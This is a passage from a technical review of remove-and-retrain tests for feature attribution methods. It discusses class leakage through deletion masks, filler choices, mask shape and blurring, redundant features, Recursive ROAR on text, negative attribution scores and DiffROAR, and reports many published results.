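The removal result has held up. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with three other networks on smaller image collections, deleting 90 percent of the pixels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all left accuracy higher than random deletion did. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 97.02 percent with Integrated Gradients and 78.62 percent with random deletion. On STL-10, a small collection of photographs, Integrated Gradients left accuracy only half a point higher, which is within the variation between runs.

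ROAR soon became a standard way to promote new attribution methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* lists 11 papers from 2019 to 2025 that used it to compare methods and four more that drew on it to develop new measures. Researchers have applied it to text, graphs and time series as well as images. Meng and colleagues made it the main measure in a 2022 benchmark on hospital records.

A recent example is *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which replaces the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients with one that introduces an image's large structures before its fine detail. In the ROAR test on CIFAR-10, removing the half of the pixels that the method ranked highest lowered accuracy to about 30 percent, and the method's accuracy curve was the lowest of all those compared. By comparison, the network that Cai and colleagues trained on the same dataset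 still reached 63 percent when a random 90 percent of pixels were removed. The paper also reports deletion tests and compares the attribution maps with object outlines, though that comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) adapts the test to tabular data. It averages each column's attribution scores over the training examples, replaces the top-scored columns with their means in every row, and retrains. The datasets are census records for 45,222 people and data on 30,000 credit-card accounts. Since every row loses the same columns, the positions of the deletions cannot reveal the label, as they might in images. But the test evaluates only one ranking for the whole dataset, so a method could explain individual predictions badly and still produce a good average.

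Other researchers avoid ROAR because of the computation that retraining requires. *H-Sets* (2026), on groups of pixels that act together in image classifiers, and *Smaller is Better* (2025), on AI systems in vehicles, both reject it for this reason and instead use ROAD (Remove and Debias), a related test that Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022. ROAD estimates each deleted pixel from its neighbours, adds a little noise, and tests the original network without retraining.

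Recent reviews value the test but disagree about its purpose. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups. They consider ROAR valuable for comparing methods but note that it does not directly assess the explanation of any particular prediction. A doctor, for example, could not use it to check whether the saliency map for one X-ray is right. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes both ROAR and ROAD but still calls testing faithfulness by removing features a serious challenge.

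Sarpong and Commey say the test's main limitation is the computation it requires. This understates its problems, because removing and keeping pixels led to nearly opposite conclusions about the basic methods in the paper that introduced both tests. They also say that no single measure should be authoritative and that studies should report where measures disagree. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also advises against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone.

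Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, leave ROAR out of their framework. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour on a particular input, and their framework covers tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. ROAR changes the model, so they say including it would require additional structure. The NeurIPS reviewer raised the same objection with the decoy pixels, and it has become more pressing as people use attributions to justify individual decisions. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Those reasons have to be true of the model that rejected the applicant, and the accuracy of a newly trained model is only indirect evidence of that.

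## How the shape of the deleted region changes the score

A network retrained for ROAR learns from images full of grey holes. It can use both the surviving pixels and the positions of the holes, which differ from image to image and may follow the outline of the object. The information in the holes raises the retrained network's accuracy. A single large hole can lower accuracy by covering the whole object, while scattered holes leave part of every region visible. Neither effect depends on whether the attribution method is right about the original network.

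### Holes that reveal the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call the first effect class information leakage. Their example is a two-class task in which the object is on either the left or the right of the image. A good attribution method gives the object's pixels the highest scores, so ROAR greys them out. The new network is trained without the object, but the position of the grey patch is enough to classify every image. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR gives the good method a bad score.

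The general argument uses mutual information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The total information that $M$ and $x'$ contain about the class is the same whichever of the two one counts first:

$$I(C;M) + I(C;x'\,|\,M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $I(C;x'\,|\,M)$ is what the image adds for someone who already has the mask. Rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

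$$\underbrace{I(C;x')}_{\text{what ROAR measures}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\,|\,M)}_{\text{surviving pixels}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\,|\,x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

ROAR is meant to measure only the first term on the right. When the altered image hides the mask, the correction is large and cancels the leak. With grey holes, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the correction is zero and the leak counts in full.

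In the left-or-right example, suppose the two classes are equally common and the background contains no clue. The surviving pixels then contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit. With grey holes, the total is 1 bit, and the new network can reach 100 percent accuracy. If the filling hid the holes completely, the correction would be 1 bit, the total would be 0 bits, and accuracy would be 50 percent, as it should be for a perfect ranking.

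The amount of information about the class limits the best possible accuracy but doesn't fully determine it. If two classes are equally common and the classifier has half a bit of information about which is correct, the best possible accuracy is between 75 and 89 percent.

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on real images by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. The masks came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. A second small network learned to tell grey filler from original pixels with almost no mistakes, so the mask is easy to detect in the altered images. The experiment doesn't show how much a network retrained by ROAR relies on the mask, since the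 surviving pixels may offer the same information.

Some of this information is presumably the outline of a ship or a horse. Some may come from the original network, which had the whole image when it produced the scores, so its prediction can influence which pixels rank highest. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had already found this problem in methods that train a second network to select the important features. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes an extreme case from that work. Some of these methods selected a black background pixel in images of handwritten digits, and the selection still predicted the digit with over 90 percent accuracy. The value of a black background pixel doesn't identify the digit, so the information had to be in its position.

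Leakage raises accuracy whether the test removes the top pixels or keeps them, which lowers a method's score in the removal test and raises it in keep-and-retrain. A random mask leaks nothing, so leakage alone could make a method score worse than random in the first test and better than random in the second. Hooker and colleagues found this pattern for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, though leakage may not be the only cause.

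### Filling the holes

Rong and colleagues proposed to hide the mask with better filler. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar (on CIFAR-10 the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89), so their method, noisy linear imputation, estimates each deleted pixel from the eight around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \frac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

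The weights add up to 1. When some of the neighbours are also missing, the method solves their equations together. It also adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours. The network that had almost perfectly spotted grey filler made many more mistakes on this blended filler.

Switching from grey to blended filler had a large effect on SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients. With grey filler, retrained accuracy was 74.94 percent after deleting the method's top 10 percent of pixels and 74.95 percent after deleting its top 50 percent. Accuracy didn't fall as more pixels were deleted, as expected if the network was using the shape of the deleted region to classify images. With blended filler, the accuracies were 69.72 and 67.52 percent. The method moved from last to first in the removal test among the four methods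 based on Integrated Gradients.

Blended filler also made retraining less necessary. The table gives rank correlations between rankings of eight attribution methods, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement.

| Orderings compared | CIFAR-10, grey | CIFAR-10, blended | Food 101, grey | Food 101, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing and keeping, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
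| Removing and keeping, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, removing | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, keeping | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods any more, so Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD. Evaluating Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds, over an hour, with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the objection that ROAR evaluates one model by training another.

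The claim that retraining is unnecessary holds on both datasets, at least for rankings, but accuracies with and without retraining still differ a lot. With half the pixels deleted, as chosen by SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, the original network reached 45.63 percent accuracy on images with blended filler, and retrained networks reached 67.52 percent. Distribution shift therefore remains, but it affects the methods similarly enough to leave their order mostly unchanged.

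The claim that removing and keeping pixels rank the methods consistently is weaker. On Food 101, whose photographs are much larger, ROAD's two rankings have a correlation of −0.03, worse than with grey filler. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the curves on Food 101 are often so close that small differences change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because a method can be good at finding useless pixels and poor at finding important ones. That is reasonable, but it makes consistency a doubtful argument for ROAD.

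Rong and colleagues also tried filling the deleted pixels with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce convincing images. Its filler was the hardest to detect, but it sometimes added features that weren't in the original image, such as new markings on a dog, and it produced artefacts when 90 percent of the pixels were missing. They recommend the simple average instead.

### Other repairs

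Another way to stop the leak is to train on masks that are unrelated to the class. Jethani and colleagues do this in EVAL-X, which trains one network on inputs with randomly chosen features missing and uses it to evaluate every attribution method. The network therefore can't learn to associate a pattern of missing features with a class.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the original network on randomly masked inputs. They then delete only a random part of the top-scored features, never more than was masked during fine-tuning. To check the measure, they degraded an attribution method with increasing amounts of randomness, so the correct order of the versions was known. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did on images, text and time series. For images, the check is less demanding than it looks, because random changes probably also break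 up the solid areas of a map, so a measure that only favoured solid areas might pass too.

Even when the choice of features doesn't leak the class, it can hide a feature that the label depends on. Puli and colleagues construct an example with three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ nine times out of ten, and if $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ nine times out of ten. An attribution method selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never $c$. When ROAR deletes the selected flip, the other two carry no information about the label, so accuracy falls to 50 percent. The method gets the best possible score even though its selections omit the feature that determines whether $a$ or $b$ matters. The selections that score highest under EVAL-X don't have this fault, but when a method may select only one feature, EVAL-X still scores the same misleading selection above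 one that always picks $c$.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all. Deletion removes a pixel completely, so if any one of several pixels is enough to identify the class, accuracy falls only when the last of them is deleted, whatever the order. The researchers generated data in which each of 64 features separated two classes, then mixed increasing amounts of noise into the correct attribution. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level.

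GOAR instead subtracts the attribution map from the image. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, then makes the result look more natural, and a new network trains on these images. On the artificial data, GOAR did favour the less noisy attributions. Without the diffusion step, every method did worse than a random map on real images because the retrained network learned to recognise the subtracted pattern, so information can evidently leak even when no region is deleted.

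GOAR's diffusion step is slow and may fail to remove smooth, large-scale patterns. The gradient and SmoothGrad ranked best on every dataset, but this may partly reflect GOAR's design, since the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change moves the model's output most. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is a legitimate test if the aim is only to rank pixels.

Their experiments provide one check on the leakage explanation. When they retrained networks on images with ROAD's blended filler, all the attribution methods still scored worse than random, as they had under ROAR. Either the filler did not hide the deleted regions well enough or something besides leakage was lowering the scores.

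### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

All of these repairs deal with what a network can learn from the mask. The mask's shape also determines how much of the picture survives, and here even two random rankings can give very different results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first posted in 2023 and revised for a workshop in 2026, compares them on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. One ranking deletes pixels scattered at random, and the other deletes a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after retraining:

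| Pixels deleted | Scattered | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

A rectangle over a tenth of the picture does more damage than deleting 70 percent of the pixels at random, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. With 90 percent of the pixels deleted at random, each 4 by 4 square still has one or two left on average, so the network gets a coarse version of the whole bird. A rectangle of the same area leaves only a margin, which may contain no bird. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable if any single pixel is missing but much harder to identify without a wheel.

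Neither ranking uses any information about the network or the photograph, yet at 90 percent they differ by almost 57 points. The meaning of "no better than random" in a ROAR test therefore depends on the shape of the random deletions. Hooker and colleagues deleted randomly scattered pixels, so in their results it means that a method lowered accuracy no more than deleting scattered pixels did. This is roughly the right comparison, apart from leakage, for the basic methods, whose deletions were also spread widely over the image. It is far too easy a test for a method that deletes solid regions, because a rectangle placed with no knowledge of the image would also pass.

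### Blurring a map improves its score

If ROAR gives higher scores when the deleted pixels form solid regions, it should be possible to improve a method's score just by blurring its attribution maps. Blurring, which uses neither the photograph nor the network, replaces each pixel's attribution value with a weighted average of the values around it, so the pixels with the highest values form clumps.

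*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* first shows with a two-pixel example that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. Each pixel is set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip, and the label equals the first pixel. A third coin flip decides which pixel is important to the model, and the attribution map correctly gives that pixel a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. ROAR deletes the higher-scored pixel. Half the time this is the first pixel, and a retrained classifier can only guess the label. Otherwise the first pixel remains and gives the label, so the best retrained classifier is right 75 percent of the time overall.

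Now a processing step replaces both scores with their sum, then subtracts a tiny amount from the second. The sum is always 3, so the map is 3 for the first pixel and slightly less for the second, whatever the model does. ROAR then always deletes the first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50 percent, which is a better score than before. The example is contrived, since subtracting the tiny amount from the first score instead would have raised accuracy to 100 percent. But it proves that a map can get a better ROAR score without containing more information about the model.

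The general principle is the data processing inequality. If someone alters a message without access to its source, the altered message cannot contain more information about the source than the original did. Here the source is the network together with the attribution method, written $Z$, the message is the map $A$, and $\tilde{A}$ is the blurred map. For any given photograph $X$,

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\,|\,X) \le I(Z;A\,|\,X)$$

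The experiments used two kinds of processing, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel and a filter that gives each pixel the highest score in the 3-by-3 square around it. They covered nine kinds of map, including baselines, on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and the house numbers of SVHN), with 10, 30 and 50 percent of the pixels deleted. That makes 81 comparisons for each test:

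| Test | Gaussian blur improved the score | 3-by-3 filter improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the differences are small, and the counts compare averages over five training runs. The effect was strongest on the bird photographs. Only Grad-CAM showed no clear gain, which makes sense because its maps are already coarse and blurry.

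ROAD is as vulnerable as ROAR to the shape of the deleted region because averaging neighbours hides the edges of a hole but cannot restore a beak that was entirely inside it. Averaging may even increase the advantage of solid holes, since an isolated missing pixel is easy to reconstruct from its neighbours.

The same bias appears without any blurring. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* measures the roughness of each method's masks by their total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is higher for speckled masks than for solid ones. Across the methods, a linear fit on total variation accounts for between 82 and 95 percent of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction deleted. The paper recommends reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores.

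The gains from blurring could still be genuine despite these results. The data processing inequality means that blurring can't add information to a map, but ROAR uses only the order of the scores. If a map is correct on average but noisy, averaging neighbouring scores can put the pixels in a better order. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that smoothing significantly improved some attribution methods on tests they designed. The correlation with total variation is ambiguous too, since smoother methods could also be more faithful. But the blurring experiment does show that a small lead in ROAR or ROAD isn't evidence of faithfulness when the methods being compared differ in smoothness.

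### The case of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects, which are solid regions. The results on rectangles and blurring therefore suggest that shape contributed to the two methods' success in ROAR, although this is an inference.

The keep-and-retrain results are consistent with the idea that solid holes do more damage than scattered ones. By the same reasoning, a solid tenth of a photograph should be less useful to a network than a scattered tenth, because its pixels mostly repeat each other. SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient did far better than random in the removal test on ImageNet, but no better than random when networks were retrained on only the tenth of pixels it ranked highest.

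Shape probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. On Birdsnap, deleting the top 10 percent of pixels ranked by VarGrad of Guided Backprop left accuracy 21 points lower than scattered deletion did. On CUB-200, deleting a random rectangle of the same size left it only about 10 points lower. The datasets and training procedures differ, but both datasets contain bird photographs, and the gap suggests that the regions VarGrad deleted covered the bird more often than random ones would. This doesn't show that VarGrad is faithful, because a method could find the bird without finding what the network uses to identify it.

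The advantage of the two variants also depends on the data. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found that the variants based on Integrated Gradients did worse in the removal test than plain Integrated Gradients, whether the filler was grey or blended.

A direct test would delete from each photograph the region marked by a different photograph's mask. This would preserve the shapes of the deleted regions but misplace them, so any advantage the correct masks still had would come from their position. Neither Hooker and colleagues nor *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* ran this control, so their results don't show how much of the two variants' lead is due to shape.

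## What the retrained model can learn from the features left behind

Even a deletion that left no visible hole would not establish what the original network relied on, because a retrained network can learn from information that the original ignored, as in the decoy-pixel example. The blended filler of Rong and colleagues does not solve this problem, because the information is in real pixels that remain in the image.

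Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem to two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that identify the label equally well. The trained model uses only $x_1$, so a correct attribution gives $x_1$ all the credit. When ROAR deletes $x_1$, the new model uses $x_2$ and accuracy does not change. ROAR therefore scores the correct attribution as useless, the same score it gives one that wrongly credits $x_2$. Both attributions pass under keep-and-retrain.

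In this example, a faithful attribution does not lower accuracy substantially more than random deletion does, although Sarpong and Commey write that it should. The example is not unusual. Zhou and colleagues cite 2020 work by D'Amour and colleagues showing that models can often reach the same accuracy through different features. Hooker and colleagues took the high accuracy of networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels as a sign that many pixels are redundant.

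### Recomputing the scores after each round

Hooker and colleagues knew of a case where redundancy makes ROAR's results badly wrong. A small decision rule such as "A or D" ignores every other feature, so a perfect attribution gives all the others a score of zero and does not rank them. If some of them duplicate A and D, they may be deleted last, and a random ranking can then beat the best possible one. Hooker and colleagues propose recomputing the scores with the new model after every retraining. They did not do this for their image networks because, they said, the experiments were too large and the results showed it was unnecessary. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* likewise notes that they observed no such case in practice. However, Hooker and colleagues report no run with recomputed scores to compare their results with.

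Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, made the comparison on text. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great". ROAR hides that word, but "liked" still gives the sentiment away. Their version, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a model and score the words of every text.
2. Replace the top-scored tenth of the words with a neutral placeholder, which keeps the length of the text unchanged.
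3. Train a new model on the altered texts.
4. Score the remaining words with the new model, hide the next tenth, and repeat.

Since the second model has to rely on "liked", a faithful method will now score that word highly, and the next round will hide it.

Suppose there are ten features, two of them interchangeable copies of the answer and eight useless, and the test deletes one at a time. If the scores are recomputed after each deletion, a faithful method removes both copies in two rounds. With the original scores, the copy the model doesn't use is tied at zero with the eight useless features, so removing both copies takes six deletions on average. A random ranking takes 7.3. Ordinary ROAR, which uses the original scores, therefore shows little difference here between a perfect method and a random one.

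Recursive ROAR still cannot show which copy the original model used. If the model relies on $x_1$, a method that picks $x_2$ first and $x_1$ in the next round has removed both after two rounds, just like a method that picks them in the correct order. The correct method is no longer penalized, but neither is the wrong one. Madsen and colleagues accept that retraining prevents them from judging the explanation of a particular model, and they present the result as applying to an architecture and a task.

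They first tried the method on the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues, using the weights of a linear model as the scores. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did worse. They then tested four kinds of score on eight text datasets and two networks, an LSTM (an older recurrent network) with an attention layer and RoBERTa (a pretrained transformer). One of the four scores is attention, the weight that the LSTM places on each word.

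To sum up a curve in one number, they divide the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the largest area possible:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of words hidden, $b$ is performance when the words are hidden at random, and $p$ is performance when they are hidden according to the method's ranking. A method that destroyed all performance at once would score 100 percent, and a random one scores 0. The table shows five of the datasets. Diabetes contains hospital records, IMDB and SST contain film reviews, SNLI contains pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other, and bAbI-3 contains artificial reasoning questions.

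| RACU (%) | Diabetes | IMDB | SNLI | SST | bAbI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: attention | 66.5 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 77.7 |
| LSTM: gradient | 57.4 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 7.6 | 73.0 |
| LSTM: gradient times input | 33.7 | 28.4 | −10.7 | 28.0 | 53.9 |
| LSTM: Integrated Gradients | 11.4 | 32.5 | −13.9 | 37.8 | 25.9 |
| RoBERTa: gradient | 57.9 | 25.4 | 50.7 | 26.1 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa: gradient times input | 53.4 | 16.9 | 41.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
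| RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients | 26.1 | 35.1 | 56.7 | 32.9 | −27.9 |

Only three of the 56 scores across all eight datasets are negative, although several on a set of anaemia records are too close to zero to count as successes. These results are much more favourable than those from photographs. No method is best in every case. Integrated Gradients comes first on SNLI with RoBERTa but last on SNLI with the recurrent network, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that it is rarely worth the computation, which is about 50 times that of the gradient.

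Recomputing the scores changed the results most on the diabetes records, which average about 2,200 words and are highly repetitive. The gradient and gradient times input did not beat random hiding on these records under ordinary ROAR, but both did under Recursive ROAR, with both networks. So redundancy can make a useful method look no better than random hiding in real data as well as in constructed examples.

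Hiding a tenth of the input at a time is probably still too coarse. On the same records, hiding the first tenth of the words according to Integrated Gradients, about 51 of them, left RoBERTa's performance at 65 percent. Hiding ten words one at a time, and training a new model after each one, lowered it to 55 percent. Doing this for every pixel on ImageNet would take too much computation.

### The sign problem

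Cai and colleagues attribute ROAR's poor results on images to a more specific group of remaining features, the pixels with strongly negative scores, which ROAR deletes last. These pixels are informative because they are usually evidence for some other class.

Handwritten digits show how a new network can exploit this. Suppose a certain stroke appears in every 1 and 7 but in no other digit, and all ten digits are equally common. In the original data, an image with the stroke is a 7 half the time. Now suppose the original network treats the stroke mainly as evidence for 1. ROAR deletes the stroke from images of a 1, where it gets a high score, but leaves it in place in images of a 7, where its score is negative. Deletion therefore makes the stroke more informative, because it now appears only in 7s and identifies them with certainty.

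Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their pictures, what is left of one 7 after deletion looks like a 1, and what is left of one 9 looks like a 4. They assume that deletion removes the shared feature from every image of one class and no image of the other, and they use an approximation in the last step of the proof. The proof establishes the mechanism, but real attribution maps are less consistent than it assumes, and the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

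Madsen and colleagues had found the same thing in text. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the test hides the word in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The presence of "bad" then predicts a positive review. RoBERTa's accuracy on bAbI-3 even rose slightly with 60 percent of the words hidden, which a loss of information cannot explain.

A pixel can get a negative score even when it supports the correct class. Many classifiers turn their raw class scores $o_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

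$$f_y = \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

A classifier might have three classes, gazelle, impala and bus, and give each a raw score of 0 when the animal's horns are hidden, so each has a probability of one third. If revealing the horns adds 1 to the gazelle score, 2 to the impala score and nothing to the bus score, the probability of "gazelle" falls to $e/(e + e^2 + 1)$, or 24.5 percent. The horns therefore get a negative attribution score for "gazelle", although they raised its raw score and made it 2.7 times as likely as "bus".

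In general, if a feature adds $\xi_k$ to the raw score of class $k$, this happens to class $y$ when

$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \sum_{k \neq y} q_k\, e^{\xi_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ without the feature, given that the class is not $y$. In the example, 2.72 lies between 1 and 4.19. The effect depends on explaining the probability. A method that explained the raw gazelle score would give the horns a positive score, so anyone running the test can avoid this particular trap.

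### Three ways around negative scores

The obvious fix is to rank pixels by the size of their scores and ignore the sign, as Hooker and colleagues did by squaring them. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-scored pixels instead of deleting them. They argue that ROAR tests whether a method finds every feature relevant to the task, which no method can do if the network ignores some of them. Keeping pixels tests only whether the features the method finds are useful. Their faster test, which fine-tunes only the last layer, also keeps the network from adapting to use features it used to ignore.

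Models fully retrained on the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest reached 98.99 percent accuracy on digits, 83.86 on CIFAR-10 and 71.99 on STL-10, compared with 78.62, 63.34 and 60.19 for random pixels. SmoothGrad's result on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same. The next table shows the results for Integrated Gradients with only the last layer fine-tuned. The results columns give, in order, accuracy on a random tenth of the pixels, the tenth with the highest scores (higher accuracy is better), and the tenth with the smallest scores regardless of sign (lower is better).

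| Network and data | Random tenth | Highest tenth | Smallest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 32.87 | 96.47 | 11.35 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 31.57 | 19.65 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | 15.30 | 36.26 | 13.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 12.98 | 24.74 | 6.92 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | 8.01 | 9.92 | 6.61 |

Integrated Gradients clearly beats random ranking on ResNet-50, both at finding useful pixels and at finding useless ones. On CIFAR-10 it finds useful pixels but is no better than chance at isolating useless ones, even when the signs of its scores are ignored. It is close to random on the Swin transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image in patches. Swin's accuracy was 47.98 percent after deleting the half of the pixels with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and 45.39 percent after random deletion. This result is slightly worse than random because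 deleting important pixels should lower accuracy more.

The accuracy of 11.35 percent on digits, with no variation between runs, is exactly the share of 1s in the standard test set, which a network gets by answering "1" to every blank image. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, and deleting the top 90 percent of pixels removes the whole digit. The result is less impressive than it looks, because ranking the pixels by brightness, without using any network, would do the same. Cai and colleagues used random deletion as their only control, so their tests cannot show how much of the Integrated Gradients ranking comes from the network and how much comes directly from the image.

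Another weakness of keeping pixels, described earlier, is that their positions can reveal the class. Freezing most of the network should reduce this effect, but the frozen layers still respond to shapes, such as a 4 formed by ten kept pixels.

### Agreement with theory as evidence

Cai and colleagues chose their three main methods as a reference. They expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad would beat the gradient. They call ROAR's results misleading partly because those results conflict with this order, and they count the new tests' agreement with it as evidence in favour of the tests.

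Choosing a test because it favours Integrated Gradients comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the test can then hardly be evidence for the method. Researchers want tests of attribution methods because theory has not settled which methods are faithful. The axioms behind Integrated Gradients do not guarantee that the tenth of pixels it ranks highest is the most useful tenth. Madsen and colleagues used a test that also deals with redundancy and did not find the expected order.

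The Swin result makes the problem clearer. Cai and colleagues took the expected ranking as support for the test, but when the ranking on Swin was different, they trusted the test and looked for a fault in Integrated Gradients. They may well be right both times, and the Swin result at least shows that the test doesn't always favour the method they expected to do best. Their argument about negative scores also holds without assuming which method is best. The test still needs to be checked on models where we know which features they rely on.

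Their explanation for the failure has a gap too. One of the two causes they suggest is cancellation, which they illustrate with the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The derivatives are $2(x_1 - x_2)$ and $-2(x_1 - x_2)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so both derivatives are zero all the way and Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero. Yet resetting either one to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

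They propose averaging over several paths, and credit such averaging with the success of a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which reached 42.92 percent on Swin, compared with 9.92 percent for the plain version. But averaging does not fix their own example. If $x_1$ changes first, it gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets −1; if $x_2$ changes first, the scores are reversed, so the average is again zero for both. Any method that treats the two features alike and whose scores add up to the change in output must give both a score of zero, because that change is zero. Random noise around the line also averages out to zero given enough samples. SmoothGrad, which uses no path, reached 27.32 percent on Swin, so the benefit may come from the smoothing.

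### Comparing the top with the bottom

At the end of their paper, Cai and colleagues suggest reading the two retraining tests together: a network trained on a method's top pixels should beat one trained on its bottom pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, had already built a test on this idea. DiffROAR trains one network on images that keep only the top-scored fraction $k$ of the pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom-scored fraction, and subtracts:

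$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the ranking is upside down.

The tables of Cai and colleagues allow the same subtraction for signed scores with a tenth of the pixels. The differences for Integrated Gradients are 2.0 points on digits, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL-10, and those for the gradient are 5.5, −1.5 and −1.7. These differences support Integrated Gradients better than its agreement with theory does, though the same doubt about brightness applies.

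Shah and colleagues tested only the gradient and ranked pixels by its absolute value, so pixels were not left behind for having negative scores, as they are in ROAR. With a simple fully connected network on SVHN, a set of house-number images, DiffROAR was positive at every fraction of pixels below 100 percent. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it was about zero. With ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever less than about 40 percent of the pixels remained, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest.

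The sign problem therefore cannot fully explain the gradient's poor results. In another experiment, with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a signed ranking did better than ranking by size when less than half of the pixels remained. Hooker and colleagues had found that removing the sign by squaring the gradients helped on larger photographs, so the effect of the sign seems to depend on the data and perhaps on exactly how the signed score is defined.

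Adversarially trained networks gave very different results, with positive DiffROAR throughout. These networks are trained on images with small changes calculated to cause errors, until their answers resist such changes. DiffROAR grew with the size of the changes used in training. On SVHN with a tenth of the pixels, adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard ones. With three other architectures and a fifth of the pixels, standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1, and adversarially trained ones about 15.

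This is good evidence that attribution quality depends on the network as well as the method. The finding is of limited use for explaining a standard network, because adversarial training produces a different network, usually one with lower accuracy on ordinary images.

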